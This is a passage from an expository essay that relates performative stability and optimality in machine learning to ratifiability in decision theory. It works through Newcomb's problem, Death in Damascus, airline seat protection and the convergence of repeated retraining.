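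That loss is small compared with the effect of refitting. When the last group arrives, the protected seats are usually the only ones left, so high-fare sales almost never exceed the protection level. Under the rule, demand should exceed that level 70% of the time. Because the airline treats sales as demand, it keeps lowering the level. In simulations that started with all 100 seats protected, the level fell over many flights to zero, the worst possible value, where the airline would earn only about 70.

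When the airline protects no seats for high-fare customers, low-fare customers fill every seat on about half of all flights. High-fare sales on those flights are zero, so the rule still sets the protection level at zero. The level is stable in the same way as a performatively stable model, because using it produces data that lead the airline to choose it again.

The number of customers who want high-fare tickets depends on whether low-fare tickets are available. Better forecasting would not solve the airline's problem, because there is no fixed high-fare demand to estimate. Kleywegt and colleagues therefore write the distribution of recorded sales as a function of the protection level. This function is a distribution map, although they do not call it that.

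### What the 2020 framework took over and what it added

By 2020, researchers outside machine learning had studied forecasts that remain correct after publication, decisions evaluated under the probabilities they produce, and repeated refitting. Perdomo and colleagues combined these ideas, though they may have reached some of them independently. They cite work on performativity in sociology and economics, but not Morgenstern, the 1954 papers, the airline model or the earlier work on decision-dependent uncertainty. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later traced the history of these ideas in economics.

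The influence of the earlier economics work is clearest in an existence result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists if the set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and the distribution map has finite sensitivity. Boundedness and continuity serve the same purpose as in the 1954 argument. The convexity condition is new and prevents the best fit from jumping between widely separated models.

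Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list several differences between performative prediction and the economic work on forecasting. A price forecast is one public number that moves a whole market, whereas a bank's model makes a separate forecast for each applicant, and that forecast can change the applicant's features and outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could predict perfectly in private, but a machine learning model usually has some error even on fixed data, which is why its stable and optimal versions can differ.

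Performative prediction differs from stochastic programming mainly in what the decision-maker has to know. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, point out that the earlier work relied on assumptions about how decisions affect the distribution. The dam's planner, for example, needs a formula for the chance of a break. Perdomo and colleagues require only a limit on how much the data can change when the model changes, so a bank can retrain without knowing why its borrowers respond as they do. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions on the loss, retraining reaches a stable model for any number of parameters, and they show how quickly.

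## Ratifiability in decision theory

A performatively stable model is still the best fit after its deployment has changed the data. In the early 1980s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a similar test for decisions, which an act passes if it still looks best to someone who has decided on it. He had in mind cases like Newcomb's problem, where deciding gives the person evidence about what is in the boxes without changing it.

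Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where he called an act's expected value under this theory its desirability. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he valued the theory largely because it did not rely on causal notions. But he agreed with causal theorists that a rational person takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whereas his theory recommended taking only one.

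Jeffrey hoped to use ratifiability to arrive at two-boxing without using causation. Under his rule, a person should choose an act that is still the most desirable once she has decided on it, rather than the one that is most desirable beforehand. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) quotes his short version of the rule: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

### Why the test separates decisions from acts

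Suppose a woman wants to test the plan of taking one box. She might assume that she takes one box and ask whether taking both would be better. Evidential theory cannot answer this, because the desirability of taking both depends on probabilities given that she takes both, and she has assumed that she does not. Skyrms (1990) points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that the probabilities of the states given an act are undefined when that act has probability zero.

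Jeffrey therefore distinguished the decision from the act that carries it out. Someone who has decided on one box will almost certainly take one box, but a stroke or a drug could still interfere. The other act keeps a small probability, so it still has a desirability. If A* is the decision to do A, then A is ratifiable when

Des(A | A*) ≥ Des(B | A*) for every alternative B.

If the woman has decided to take one box, she has good reason to think that the million is there. If her hand slipped and she took both, the slip would be no evidence about the prediction, because the predictor relied on whatever led to her decision. Taking both would therefore get her $1,000 more, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, the box that might hold the million is probably empty, and slipping and taking only that one would cost her $1,000, so only the decision to take both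 is ratifiable.

This result depends on the decision screening off the act from the prediction, so that once the decision is known, the act gives no more information about the prediction. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which this fails. Two prisoners who think alike face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which confessing is the uncooperative choice. Anything that stopped one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. If one decides to confess but stays silent, the other has therefore probably stayed silent too, which is better for both than if both confess. So staying silent is ratifiable and confessing is not, the opposite of what Jeffrey wanted. According to Sobel, this case turned Jeffrey against the rule in 1983, as he was finishing the second edition of his book.

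Sobel found van Fraassen's case far-fetched because a stroke or a drug would have to affect both prisoners at once. In the case he offered instead, a man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the stall has sold out. The man believes that the screen flashes a subliminal message whenever there is popcorn, and that he will go to the stall only if the message influences him.

If the man has decided to go, he expects to find popcorn, so going is ratifiable. If he has decided to stay but finds himself walking to the stall anyway, the message has probably worked on him, which means there is popcorn and going is better. So staying is not ratifiable. But he is nearly sure there is no popcorn, and Sobel concludes that staying is his only sensible course.

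### A causal definition

Skyrms gives a definition that does not need slips. He separates the acts from the states, which are facts that the acts cannot influence, such as what is in the boxes. The expected utility of B on the supposition that the agent does A is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(B, K),

where the sum runs over the states K, and V(B, K) is the value of doing B in state K. An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B. In other words, the agent works out how likely each state is if she does A, and then compares all the acts using those probabilities.

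By this definition, both options in Sobel's cinema are ratifiable. The man would expect popcorn if he went and none if he stayed, and either choice would suit what he then expected. The test no longer rules out staying, but it does not recommend it either.

The definition requires the agent to judge which facts an act can influence, which Jeffrey wanted to avoid. Skyrms notes that once the agent has made that judgement, it is simplest to maximise causal expected utility directly. He thinks ratifiability matters more as an equilibrium concept, the single-agent counterpart of equilibrium in games. Ratifiability has also interested causal decision theorists, whose own theory gives unstable advice in cases like Death in Damascus.

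### Must a rational choice be ratifiable?

The case for requiring ratifiability has five steps.

1. A rational choice is best in light of all the relevant beliefs that the agent holds when she makes it. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, defends this principle.
2. An agent who has decided on an act but has not yet performed it knows what she has decided.
3. If the decision is not ratifiable, this knowledge makes some other act look better.
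4. So when the time comes to act, carrying out the decision is irrational.
5. The agent could have foreseen this, so the decision was irrational from the start.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, supports the last step with the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He also uses the maxim against evidential decision theory, because someone who takes one box knows that whatever she saw inside it, she would wish she had taken both. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* treats deciding as forming an intention, so an unratifiable decision forms an intention that gives the agent a reason to drop it.

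Skyrms proves that some agents always choose ratifiable acts. Suppose a woman knows that she will learn one of several facts and then do whatever is best given that fact. She also knows which act each fact would lead her to choose. Several of the facts might lead her to the same act, A. Since A is best given each of these facts, it is also best if she supposes only that one of them is true. She knows that she will do A if and only if one of them is true, so A is also best on the supposition that she will do it, which makes it ratifiable.

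The theorem requires an agent to know a great deal about herself. In Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor, she would have to be certain from the start that she will take both boxes and find the second one empty. In a problem like Death in Damascus, no agent could consistently have this self-knowledge, because there is no ratifiable act to foresee.

Death in Damascus is also a difficulty for step 5. If rationality requires ratifiability, the man will be irrational whatever he does. Skyrms suggests that someone who recognises such a problem may as well forget about ratifiability, choose the act that currently has the highest expected utility, and accept the regret.

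William Harper replied by letting the man toss a coin. Choosing an act by chance is called a mixed act, and choosing one directly is called a pure act. If the man has decided to toss, he thinks the appointment book is equally likely to name either city, so going straight to one of them would be no better than tossing.

Paul Weirich objects that Death might know about the coin and punish the man for using it by finding him wherever he goes. Randomising might also lower the man's utility, or the predictor might foresee how the coin will land. Armendt replies that such stories artificially restrict the agent's options, but he also warns against solving a problem by adding options to it.

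Other problems have several ratifiable acts. In one of Skyrms's examples, a "nice demon" predicts which of two acts a person will choose. If the prediction is right, the person gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. If she is 90% sure that the demon has predicted the first, causal theory recommends the first, even though people who choose the second get twice as much.

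A defender can answer that ratifiability is only a necessary condition, so the agent needs a second rule to choose among the acts that pass. Schwarz describes a popular proposal from the early 1980s to choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility. For the nice demon, this rule selects the first act if the agent uses causal expected utility and her present beliefs, but the second if she uses Jeffrey's desirability.

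This reply does not help when the only ratifiable act is a bad one. Suppose that a reliable demon predicts which of three acts a person will choose, and that she receives these amounts:

| | Predicted act 1 | Predicted act 2 | Predicted act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Act 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who settles on act 1 would do better with act 3, and vice versa, so neither is ratifiable. Act 2 is ratifiable, because someone who settles on it would get nothing from any of the three acts. But act 2 yields nothing in every case, whereas the others yield 1 when the demon is right. Skyrms mentions a game with the same structure, in which the only ratifiable option is never better than the others and sometimes worse.

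If the person can toss a coin between acts 1 and 3, and the demon can only guess which one she will end up doing, the coin toss is ratifiable too. If she can't toss a coin, it is hard to see why she should choose act 2. I therefore doubt that ratifiability is even a necessary condition for choosing among pure acts.

*Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* (2014) describes counterexamples to the requirement that agents choose only ratifiable options, and to a weaker "lexical" rule that agents should prefer ratifiable options when there are any.

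### Deliberation as a process

To test whether an act is ratifiable, we suppose that the agent has finished deliberating. Skyrms also studied the deliberation itself. In his models, the agent starts by assigning a probability to choosing each act, and then repeats three steps.

1. She works out each act's expected utility from her present beliefs about the states.
2. She becomes more inclined towards acts that look better than her present expectation for the whole problem.
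3. She treats her new inclinations as evidence and revises her beliefs about the states.

She stops when further steps change nothing. Like the forecaster in the cobweb market, she may approach this point smoothly, overshoot it or keep circling it.

Suppose the man in Damascus is certain that Death's book is right, so his probability that it names Aleppo always equals his probability p of going there. His chance of surviving is 1 − p in Aleppo and p in Damascus, so Aleppo's advantage is 1 − 2p. If he starts with p at 0.7 and changes it by a quarter of this advantage in each round of deliberation, p goes to 0.6, then 0.55, and so on towards 0.5. If he changes it by the whole advantage each time, p alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. Armendt notes that continuous adjustment always settles in this problem, and that adjustment in steps settles if the changes shrink suitably over time.

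When the man assigns probability 0.5 to going to each city, the two look equally good, so he has no reason to change his inclinations. But he still has to pick one, and once he is sure which he will pick, he will again prefer the other. Deliberation has therefore brought him to a stable state of mind without making either pure act ratifiable.

Armendt uses this process to answer Andy Egan's objection to causal decision theory. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is a good shot and would gain from killing him, but a miss would be disastrous. She also knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion, and the theory recommends shooting. Egan considers shooting plainly irrational, because if she shoots, she will probably miss.

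Armendt replies that causal theory recommends shooting only on Mary's initial beliefs. As she becomes inclined to shoot, she learns that she probably has the lesion, and the theory then recommends refraining. On this reply, causal theory does not require Mary to take a bad shot, but it still does not fully capture Egan's judgement. If she deliberates until her inclinations settle, the two acts will look equally good to her, so the theory will permit her to shoot. Ratifiability does not decide between the acts either, because neither is ratifiable. Refraining looks better if she has decided to shoot, and shooting looks better if she has decided to refrain, since she then probably lacks the lesion.

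Arntzenius accepts that this instability is a problem for causal theory, and he requires a rational agent's inclinations to be in equilibrium when deliberation ends. He calls the probabilities she then gives to her own acts a mixed decision, though she does not choose by flipping a coin. His theory therefore determines whether those probabilities are rational, but not which act is. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the proposal depends on miscalculating expected utilities.

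### Reconciling evidential and causal theory

Deliberation might also lead evidential theory to recommend taking both boxes, as Jeffrey first wanted. Suppose a woman felt a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million was in the box. Once she knew whether she felt the tickle, her choice would give her no further evidence about the million, so evidential theory would recommend taking both boxes. Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires can have the same effect, because the predictor can foresee her choice only through its causes, and in a rational agent those causes operate through her beliefs and desires.

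*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains why Skyrms doubted that this would work. In Skyrms's model, the evidential link between her act and the million is strong while the woman is undecided and disappears as she becomes certain of either act. While she is undecided, taking one box looks better, so she leans towards it. As she nears certainty, the link weakens, taking both boxes looks better and she leans back towards taking both. She can get stuck nearly, but never quite, sure that she will take one box.

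Huttegger objects that the agent has stopped thinking too soon. Her choice would still give her evidence about the million at that point, so she has more to learn about herself. In his model, the link between her choice and the million keeps weakening as she reflects, even when the two acts look equally good. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but she eventually becomes certain that she will take both.

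With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, taking one box looks better to the agent as long as the million is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier if she takes one box than if she takes two. Reflection must therefore remove almost all of the correlation between her choice and the prediction before she prefers two boxes. Huttegger does not think that reflection can always do this. The predictor may know something about how she decides that she cannot discover by reflection, in which case she may still take one box. He argues that such an agent lacks "integrity", because her choice depends on something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts.

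David Lewis objected that decision theory should also advise people who lack full self-knowledge. Paul Horwich, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that a person may know her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce her choice. Huttegger replies to Lewis that he himself is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that whether real people can follow them is a separate question.

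Sobel's popcorn case limits the reconciliation in another way. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the second box holds, so evidential theory must recommend it once the choice is no longer evidence about the contents. In the popcorn case, no act is better in every state. Sobel argues that an evidential deliberator would become increasingly confident that he was going for popcorn, and therefore that there was popcorn. Even if his choice then stopped being evidence about the popcorn, he would still be convinced that he should go.

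Jeffrey eventually gave up trying to solve Newcomb's problem. Later, in *Decision*, he considers a smoker who believes that a single gene inclines people to smoke and also causes cancer. Jeffrey argues that if the gene has already fixed how likely the smoker is to quit, the smoker has no decision left to make and is finding out what he will do. He came to think that Newcomb's problem also leaves no decision to make, and compared it to Escher's picture of a staircase that always climbs but returns to where it began.

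## How performative stability corresponds to ratifiability

The tests for ratifiability and performative stability have the same form. In both, one choice fixes the world, and every choice is then judged in that world.

### One function for both tests

Let V(p; p′) be the expected reward of following policy p′ in an environment determined by policy p. The environment might contain a pair of boxes that a predictor filled after studying p, or it might be a road where drivers have adapted to p.

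- A policy p is stable, and ratifiable, if p′ = p maximises V(p; p′), with p held fixed.
- It is optimal if it maximises V(p; p), where the policy that sets the world is also the one that acts in it.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) defines stable and optimal policies by letting one policy determine the rewards and transition probabilities while another acts under them. The values of V form the same kind of grid as the decoupled risks, except that higher numbers are better. For problems with many states, *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes local from global stability.

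The terms of the two fields then match as follows.

| Machine learning | Decision theory | In the function V |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model | Decision | p |
| Refitted model | Act | p′ |
| Data that the deployed model induces | State that the predictor has arranged | The world set by p |
| Decoupled performative risk | Expected utility of B on the supposition of A | V(p; p′) |
| Performative risk | Jeffrey's desirability | V(p; p) |
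| Performatively stable | Ratifiable | p′ = p maximises V(p; p′) |
| Performatively optimal | Most desirable | p maximises V(p; p) |

Performative risk matches desirability because, as Skyrms points out, an act's desirability equals its expected utility on the supposition that the agent performs it. Evidential decision theory maximises desirability, so it selects the highest entry on the diagonal.

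Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that policy. In a problem with one state, this is the same as stability, because V(p; p′) is an average of the actions' rewards, weighted by how often p′ takes them. That average is as high as possible only if p′ never takes an inferior action.

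Performative stability corresponds to Skyrms's causal definition of ratifiability, not Jeffrey's original one, because a developer does not need slips of the hand to evaluate an option she has not chosen. She can score any model on last month's loans, and her choice of which model to score gives her no evidence about how the borrowers behaved. Bell and colleagues likewise define the reward of every action under every policy, including actions that the policy never takes.

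Keeping p and p′ apart also avoids a circular dependence between prediction and decision. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects the person to take one box. A person who takes one box only when the million is missing will prove any prediction wrong. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) avoids this by treating an accurate prediction as dependent on the person's decision rule rather than on the decision. The predictor could fill the box if the rule is to take one box on seeing it full. The prediction can then influence the decision without depending on it.

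### Newcomb's problem

Bell and colleagues use smaller sums than Nozick did. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. Let p be the policy's chance of taking one box. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with that probability, so taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. A person who takes one box with probability p′ therefore expects

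V(p; p′) = 10p + 5(1 − p′).

The first term depends only on the prediction and the second only on the act. The second term is largest at p′ = 0 for every p, so always taking both boxes is the only stable policy, and it earns 5. Setting p′ equal to p gives V(p; p) = 5 + 5p, which is largest at p = 1, so always taking one box is optimal and earns 10.

If a developer deployed the policy of always taking one box, the opaque box would always be full. She would conclude from her records that taking both boxes would have earned 15 instead of 10. She would then retrain the policy to take both boxes, the predictor would leave the opaque box empty, and her earnings would fall to 5.

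Raising the chance of taking one box by one percentage point lowers the expected payoff by 0.05 through the act and raises it by 0.10 through the prediction. The test for stability counts only the loss, while the test for optimality counts both effects.

An example from Mandal and colleagues has a similar structure but a less extreme optimum. There is one state and two actions, a and b. If the deployed policy takes a with probability θ, then a earns 1/2 − εθ and b earns 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a positive number below 1/4. Acting on θ′ in the world set by θ therefore earns

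V(θ; θ′) = 1/2 + εθ(1 − 2θ′)

per step. Action a is never the better one, but a policy that sometimes takes it makes b more rewarding. The only stable policy is always to take b, which earns 1/2. The optimal policy takes a a quarter of the time and earns 1/2 + ε/8. If ε is 0.2, these are 0.5 and 0.525.

### Death in Damascus

Let p now be the chance of going to Aleppo, and let survival be worth 10. Death knows p but not which city the man will end up in, and it goes to Aleppo with probability p. The man survives in Aleppo if Death is in Damascus, and the reverse, so

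V(p; p′) = 10p′(1 − p) + 10(1 − p′)p.

If p is below 1/2, Aleppo is the safer city and the best response is p′ = 1. If p is above 1/2, the best response is p′ = 0. The policy is a best response to itself only at p = 1/2, so the even mixture is the only stable policy. It is also optimal, because V(p; p) = 20p(1 − p). This value is 0 if the man is sure to go to one city and reaches its maximum of 5 at p = 1/2.

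The mixture is stable only in the sense that no other policy does better in the environment it creates. Every policy earns 5 there, so a developer who retrained on the resulting data would have no reason to keep the mixture or to change it.

Bell and colleagues also study an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Going to Aleppo then earns 10 − 5p, and staying earns 10p. These are equal at p = 2/3, which is again both the only stable policy and the optimal one, with a reward of 6.67.

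### A coordination game against a copy

In the third problem, an agent plays a game against an opponent who draws an action from the same policy. Both receive 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. With p as the chance of choosing a,

V(p; p′) = 2pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′).

Choosing a earns 2p and choosing b earns 1 − p. Three policies are best responses to themselves.

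| Chance of choosing a | Reward for a | Reward for b | Reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only p = 1 is optimal. The example uses the payoffs of Skyrms's nice demon and adds mixed policies. The mixture at 1/3 is the worst policy, since V(p; p) = 3p² − 2p + 1 has its minimum there. Miller and colleagues constructed a case in which the only stable model has the highest risk. Here two better stable policies exist, but the stability test does not rank them above the mixture.

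In Death in Damascus and the coordination game, the optimal policy is stable, and in Newcomb's problem it isn't. The reason is a symmetry. In the first two problems, exchanging the act and the prediction leaves the reward unchanged, so V(p; p′) = V(p′; p). This guarantees that every optimal policy is stable:

1. Suppose p is not stable. Then shifting p′ slightly away from p, in some direction, raises V.
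2. By the symmetry, shifting the prediction by the same amount and leaving the act alone raises V equally.
3. Deploying the shifted policy makes both shifts at once, which raises V by roughly twice as much if the shift is small.
4. So p was not optimal.

Newcomb's problem lacks this symmetry. A person who takes both boxes when the predictor expected one gets 15, while a person who takes one when the predictor expected both gets nothing. Taking both boxes raises the payoff for any given prediction, but a prediction that the person will take both lowers it.

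### What the literature says about the match

The most explicit statement of this correspondence is in an appendix to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023). The paper studies an expert whose forecast affects the outcome and whose score would reward honesty if the forecast had no effect on the outcome. The appendix proves that a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, and that both conditions are equivalent to a Nash equilibrium between the expert and a second player who predicts the forecast's consequences.

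They then connect this to decision theory. If the expert follows causal decision theory and believes that the forecast is linked to the outcome but has no causal influence on it, the only ratifiable decision is such an equilibrium. They add that performative optimality would correspond to an expert who follows an evidential theory.

For policies, the correspondence follows from the definitions, but neither of the two main papers points it out. Bell and colleagues define ratifiable policies without mentioning performative prediction. Mandal and colleagues cite them but say that Bell and colleagues' setting has no notion of equilibrium, because the environment responds to the policy at random. This seems mistaken, because the policy determines the probability of each response, so V is well defined once we average over the responses. A ratifiable policy is then an equilibrium of the kind that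 Mandal and colleagues call stable, and Bell and colleagues prove that one always exists if the environment's response is continuous.

The link between evidential theory and optimality predates both papers. Skyrms credits Walliser (1988) with noticing that maximising Jeffrey's value is related to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first and the other responds.

### Timing and causation

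In Newcomb's problem, at the moment when the person faces the boxes, causal decision theory recommends the stable choice and evidential decision theory recommends the optimal one. This correspondence does not hold in the ordinary case of deploying a model.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two theories as formulas that differ in one term. Let s be a hidden state, such as the contents of the box, a the act and e the outcome. Each theory weighs the value of e by its probability:

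- causal: the sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s)
- evidential: the sum over s of P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

The causal formula uses P(s) because the state came before the act. A person who follows it holds the prediction fixed at what she believes it is and picks the best p′ in that row of the grid. A person who follows the evidential formula lets her beliefs about the prediction vary with the act, and so moves along the diagonal.

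When a bank deploys a model, the deployment affects how borrowers then behave. A causal decision theorist must count this effect like any other, so she compares models by the data each would bring about, that is, by their performative risk. Oesterheld and colleagues make their statement on the condition that the forecast does not causally influence the outcome, but here it does.

The verdict therefore depends on what the person is choosing and when.

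| Choice | Can it change the world it meets? | Causal theory | Evidential theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy, before anyone predicts it or responds to it | Yes | Optimal policy | Optimal policy |
| An act, after a hidden prediction | No, but it is evidence about the prediction | Best response to the expected prediction | Optimal policy |
| A model, scored on records already in hand | No, and it is no evidence about them | Best fit | Best fit |

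Newcomb's problem can include the first two choices. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent who can sign a contract that gives it a reason to take one box. An agent that follows causal decision theory signs only if it can do so before the prediction. This agrees with the reconciliation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which separates the evaluation of cultivating a disposition to take one box from the evaluation of the act. A developer who deploys a fixed policy is like someone who chooses a disposition, because the software carries out the policy without reconsidering when it reaches the boxes.

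The first row of the table assumes that the choice of policy is not a sign of something it doesn't cause. Suppose a bank tends to adopt strict lending models when a recession is coming. Defaults will then be common under strict models, even if strictness prevents some of them. An evidential theorist who knew only this correlation might avoid strict models. The correlation doesn't affect performative risk, because the distribution map describes what would follow from an intervention. The optimal model here is therefore the causal answer and not the evidential one, although an evidential theorist who had seen the economic forecast would probably choose the same model.

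The strength of the causal link also matters. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) examines how well people would do in Newcomb's problem if someone could set which decision theory they follow. Let Δ be the amount by which following causal instead of evidential decision theory raises the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. Followers of causal theory always gain the small sum, but their chance of getting the large sum is lower by Δ, so they do better on average if Δ is below the ratio of the small sum to the large one. That ratio is 0.1% for Nozick's sums and 50% for those of Bell and colleagues.

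This calculation suggests when a deployment would be a true Newcomb problem. Suppose 100 manufacturers sell equal numbers of self-driving cars that look alike, and other drivers respond to how the average car behaves. Giving way at a junction is worth 5 more to a car than standing firm, whatever the other drivers do. But if every car stood firm, drivers would stop cutting in, which would be worth 10 to each car. The reward is again 10p + 5(1 − p′), where p is the average chance that a car stands firm and p′ is the chance that one particular manufacturer's car does.

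A manufacturer that switches from always giving way to always standing firm raises the average by one percentage point. It gains 0.1 from the drivers' response and loses 5 at the junctions, so causal theory recommends that it keep giving way. If all 100 manufacturers reason like this, each earns 5, when each could have earned 10. A manufacturer that was sure the others would choose as it did would have evidential reason to stand firm. Here stability is close to what causal theory recommends, because each manufacturer's choice is strong evidence about the conditions it will face but has little effect on them.

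Even a single manufacturer may profit by departing from the optimal policy for a while. Suppose it sells all the cars, the cars always stand firm, and drivers take a month to notice any change. Switching to giving way earns 15 in the first month and 5 in every later month, instead of 10 a month throughout. A manager who will be judged after three weeks should switch on causal grounds, since the drivers' present habits are as fixed as the contents of the boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the manager must keep the new policy for a year, the later losses outweigh the first month's gain, so switching is a mistake.

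A developer who keeps retraining her model treats the latest data as fixed in each round, although deploying the new model will change the data. If she wants low loss after people have responded, she is not following causal decision theory, because she ignores an effect of her choice.

### Model classes and available acts

A model is stable only relative to the models the developer compares it with. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* explicitly defines both stability and optimality relative to a benchmark class of predictors.

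In the earlier coin example, suppose the clue is equally often 1 and −1, and both μ and ε are 0.2. A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.25. No other constant forecast does better on the same flips, so this forecast is stable among constant forecasts. But a model that uses the clue, with θ = 0.2, would have a loss of 0.21 on those flips, so the constant forecast is unstable in the wider class that includes such models.

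Whether a ratifiable act exists similarly depends on which acts are available, since the man in Damascus has one only if he can toss a coin.

But a decision theorist usually takes the available acts as given by the agent's situation, while a developer chooses the class of models, often for convenience, and a better model outside it may be easy to build. If a bank's model is stable among those that use only income and debt, retraining could still change it once the bank started recording applicants' savings.

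### A norm and a stopping point

Philosophers who defend ratifiability present it as a requirement on rational choice, but machine learning researchers studied stability for a more practical reason. According to Miller and colleagues, they mainly wanted to remove the need for retraining, and the nearly minimal risk that stable models sometimes have was a useful by-product.

A counterexample therefore has different consequences in the two fields. If a person could rationally choose an unratifiable act, the requirement that rational choices be ratifiable would be false. If a stable policy earns 5 when another would earn 10, retraining still stops at that policy, and a developer who dislikes the result can use another method.

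Oesterheld and colleagues show that the training method can determine whether a system moves towards a stable or an optimal forecast, without anyone choosing a decision theory. Suppose a system makes a forecast, observes the outcome, and adjusts the forecast in the direction that would have improved its score on that outcome. This adjustment treats the outcome as fixed, so if training converges, it converges to a stable forecast. If the system instead estimates how its average score changes with the forecast, the estimate includes the forecast's influence on the outcome, and training moves towards an optimal forecast.

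In the Newcomb example, the first kind of adjustment follows a slope of −5 towards taking both boxes, and the second follows a slope of +5 towards taking one box. Bell and colleagues also use ratifiability descriptively. They use it to determine which policies certain learning systems can settle on, and leave open whether it is a sound principle of rationality.

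## When repeated retraining converges

Repeatedly refitting a model to the latest data can converge only to a stable model, but it may never converge. In the wheat markets, refitting converged only where the price moved by less than the forecast did. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this condition.

### Two ways to retrain

In repeated risk minimisation, the developer deploys a model, collects the data that follow, and deploys the model that fits those data best:

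θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ), where G(θ) is the model θ′ with the lowest Risk(θ′, D(θ)).

A model is stable when G returns it unchanged. For the biased coin, with μ and ε both 0.2, the best fit to the data that θ produces is 0.2 + 0.2θ. A forecaster who starts at 0 therefore moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching the stable value of 0.25. Each round cuts the remaining distance by four fifths.

Repeated gradient descent makes only a small adjustment between deployments. The gradient of the loss is its slope in each parameter, so a step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. With a step size of η, the rule is

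θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average gradient at θₜ on data from D(θₜ)).

With η = 0.25, the coin's forecaster goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.16 and 0.196. She is heading for 0.25 again, but more slowly.

### The contraction theorem

The theorem has three conditions. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models already used the first two.

- **Sensitivity.** D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart.
- **Strong convexity.** For any two models, ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖², where ∇ℓ is the gradient. The slope of the loss therefore rises by at least γ per unit of distance.
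- **Joint smoothness.** The gradient changes by at most β when the parameters move by one unit, and by at most β when the case z does: ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z; θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ and ‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Under these conditions, for any two models,

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and after t rounds of retraining the model's distance from it is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance.

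To see why, let d be the distance between two deployed models θ and θ′, and let r be the distance between the models that best fit the data each deployment produces.

1. On the data from θ′, the average loss has a slope of zero at its best fit, G(θ′).
2. Replacing those data with the data from θ moves the cases by at most εd on average. By smoothness, the slope at G(θ′) is now at most βεd.
3. On the data from θ, the slope is zero at G(θ) and rises by at least γ per unit of distance. At G(θ′), which is r away, it is at least γr.
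4. So γr ≤ βεd, which means that r ≤ ρd.

The shift in the data pushes the two best fits apart, and strong convexity limits how far. (Step 1 can fail if the best fit is at the edge of the allowed range, but the published proof covers that case too.)

Convergence then follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. If G reduces the distance between any two models to at most ρ times what it was, with ρ below 1, then each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before. The steps therefore have a finite total length, and the models converge to one that G leaves unchanged. Only one such model exists, because if there were two, G would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they were.

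The speed of convergence depends heavily on ρ. Under the bound, the distance falls to a thousandth of its initial value in at most 10 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 66 if it is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99.

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε and the bound is exact. In the three wheat markets, ρ is 0.5, 1 and 1.5. In other problems, retraining may converge even with ρ above 1, since the theorem allows for the worst case, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model. In the example where retraining led to the worst model, ρ was 0.8.

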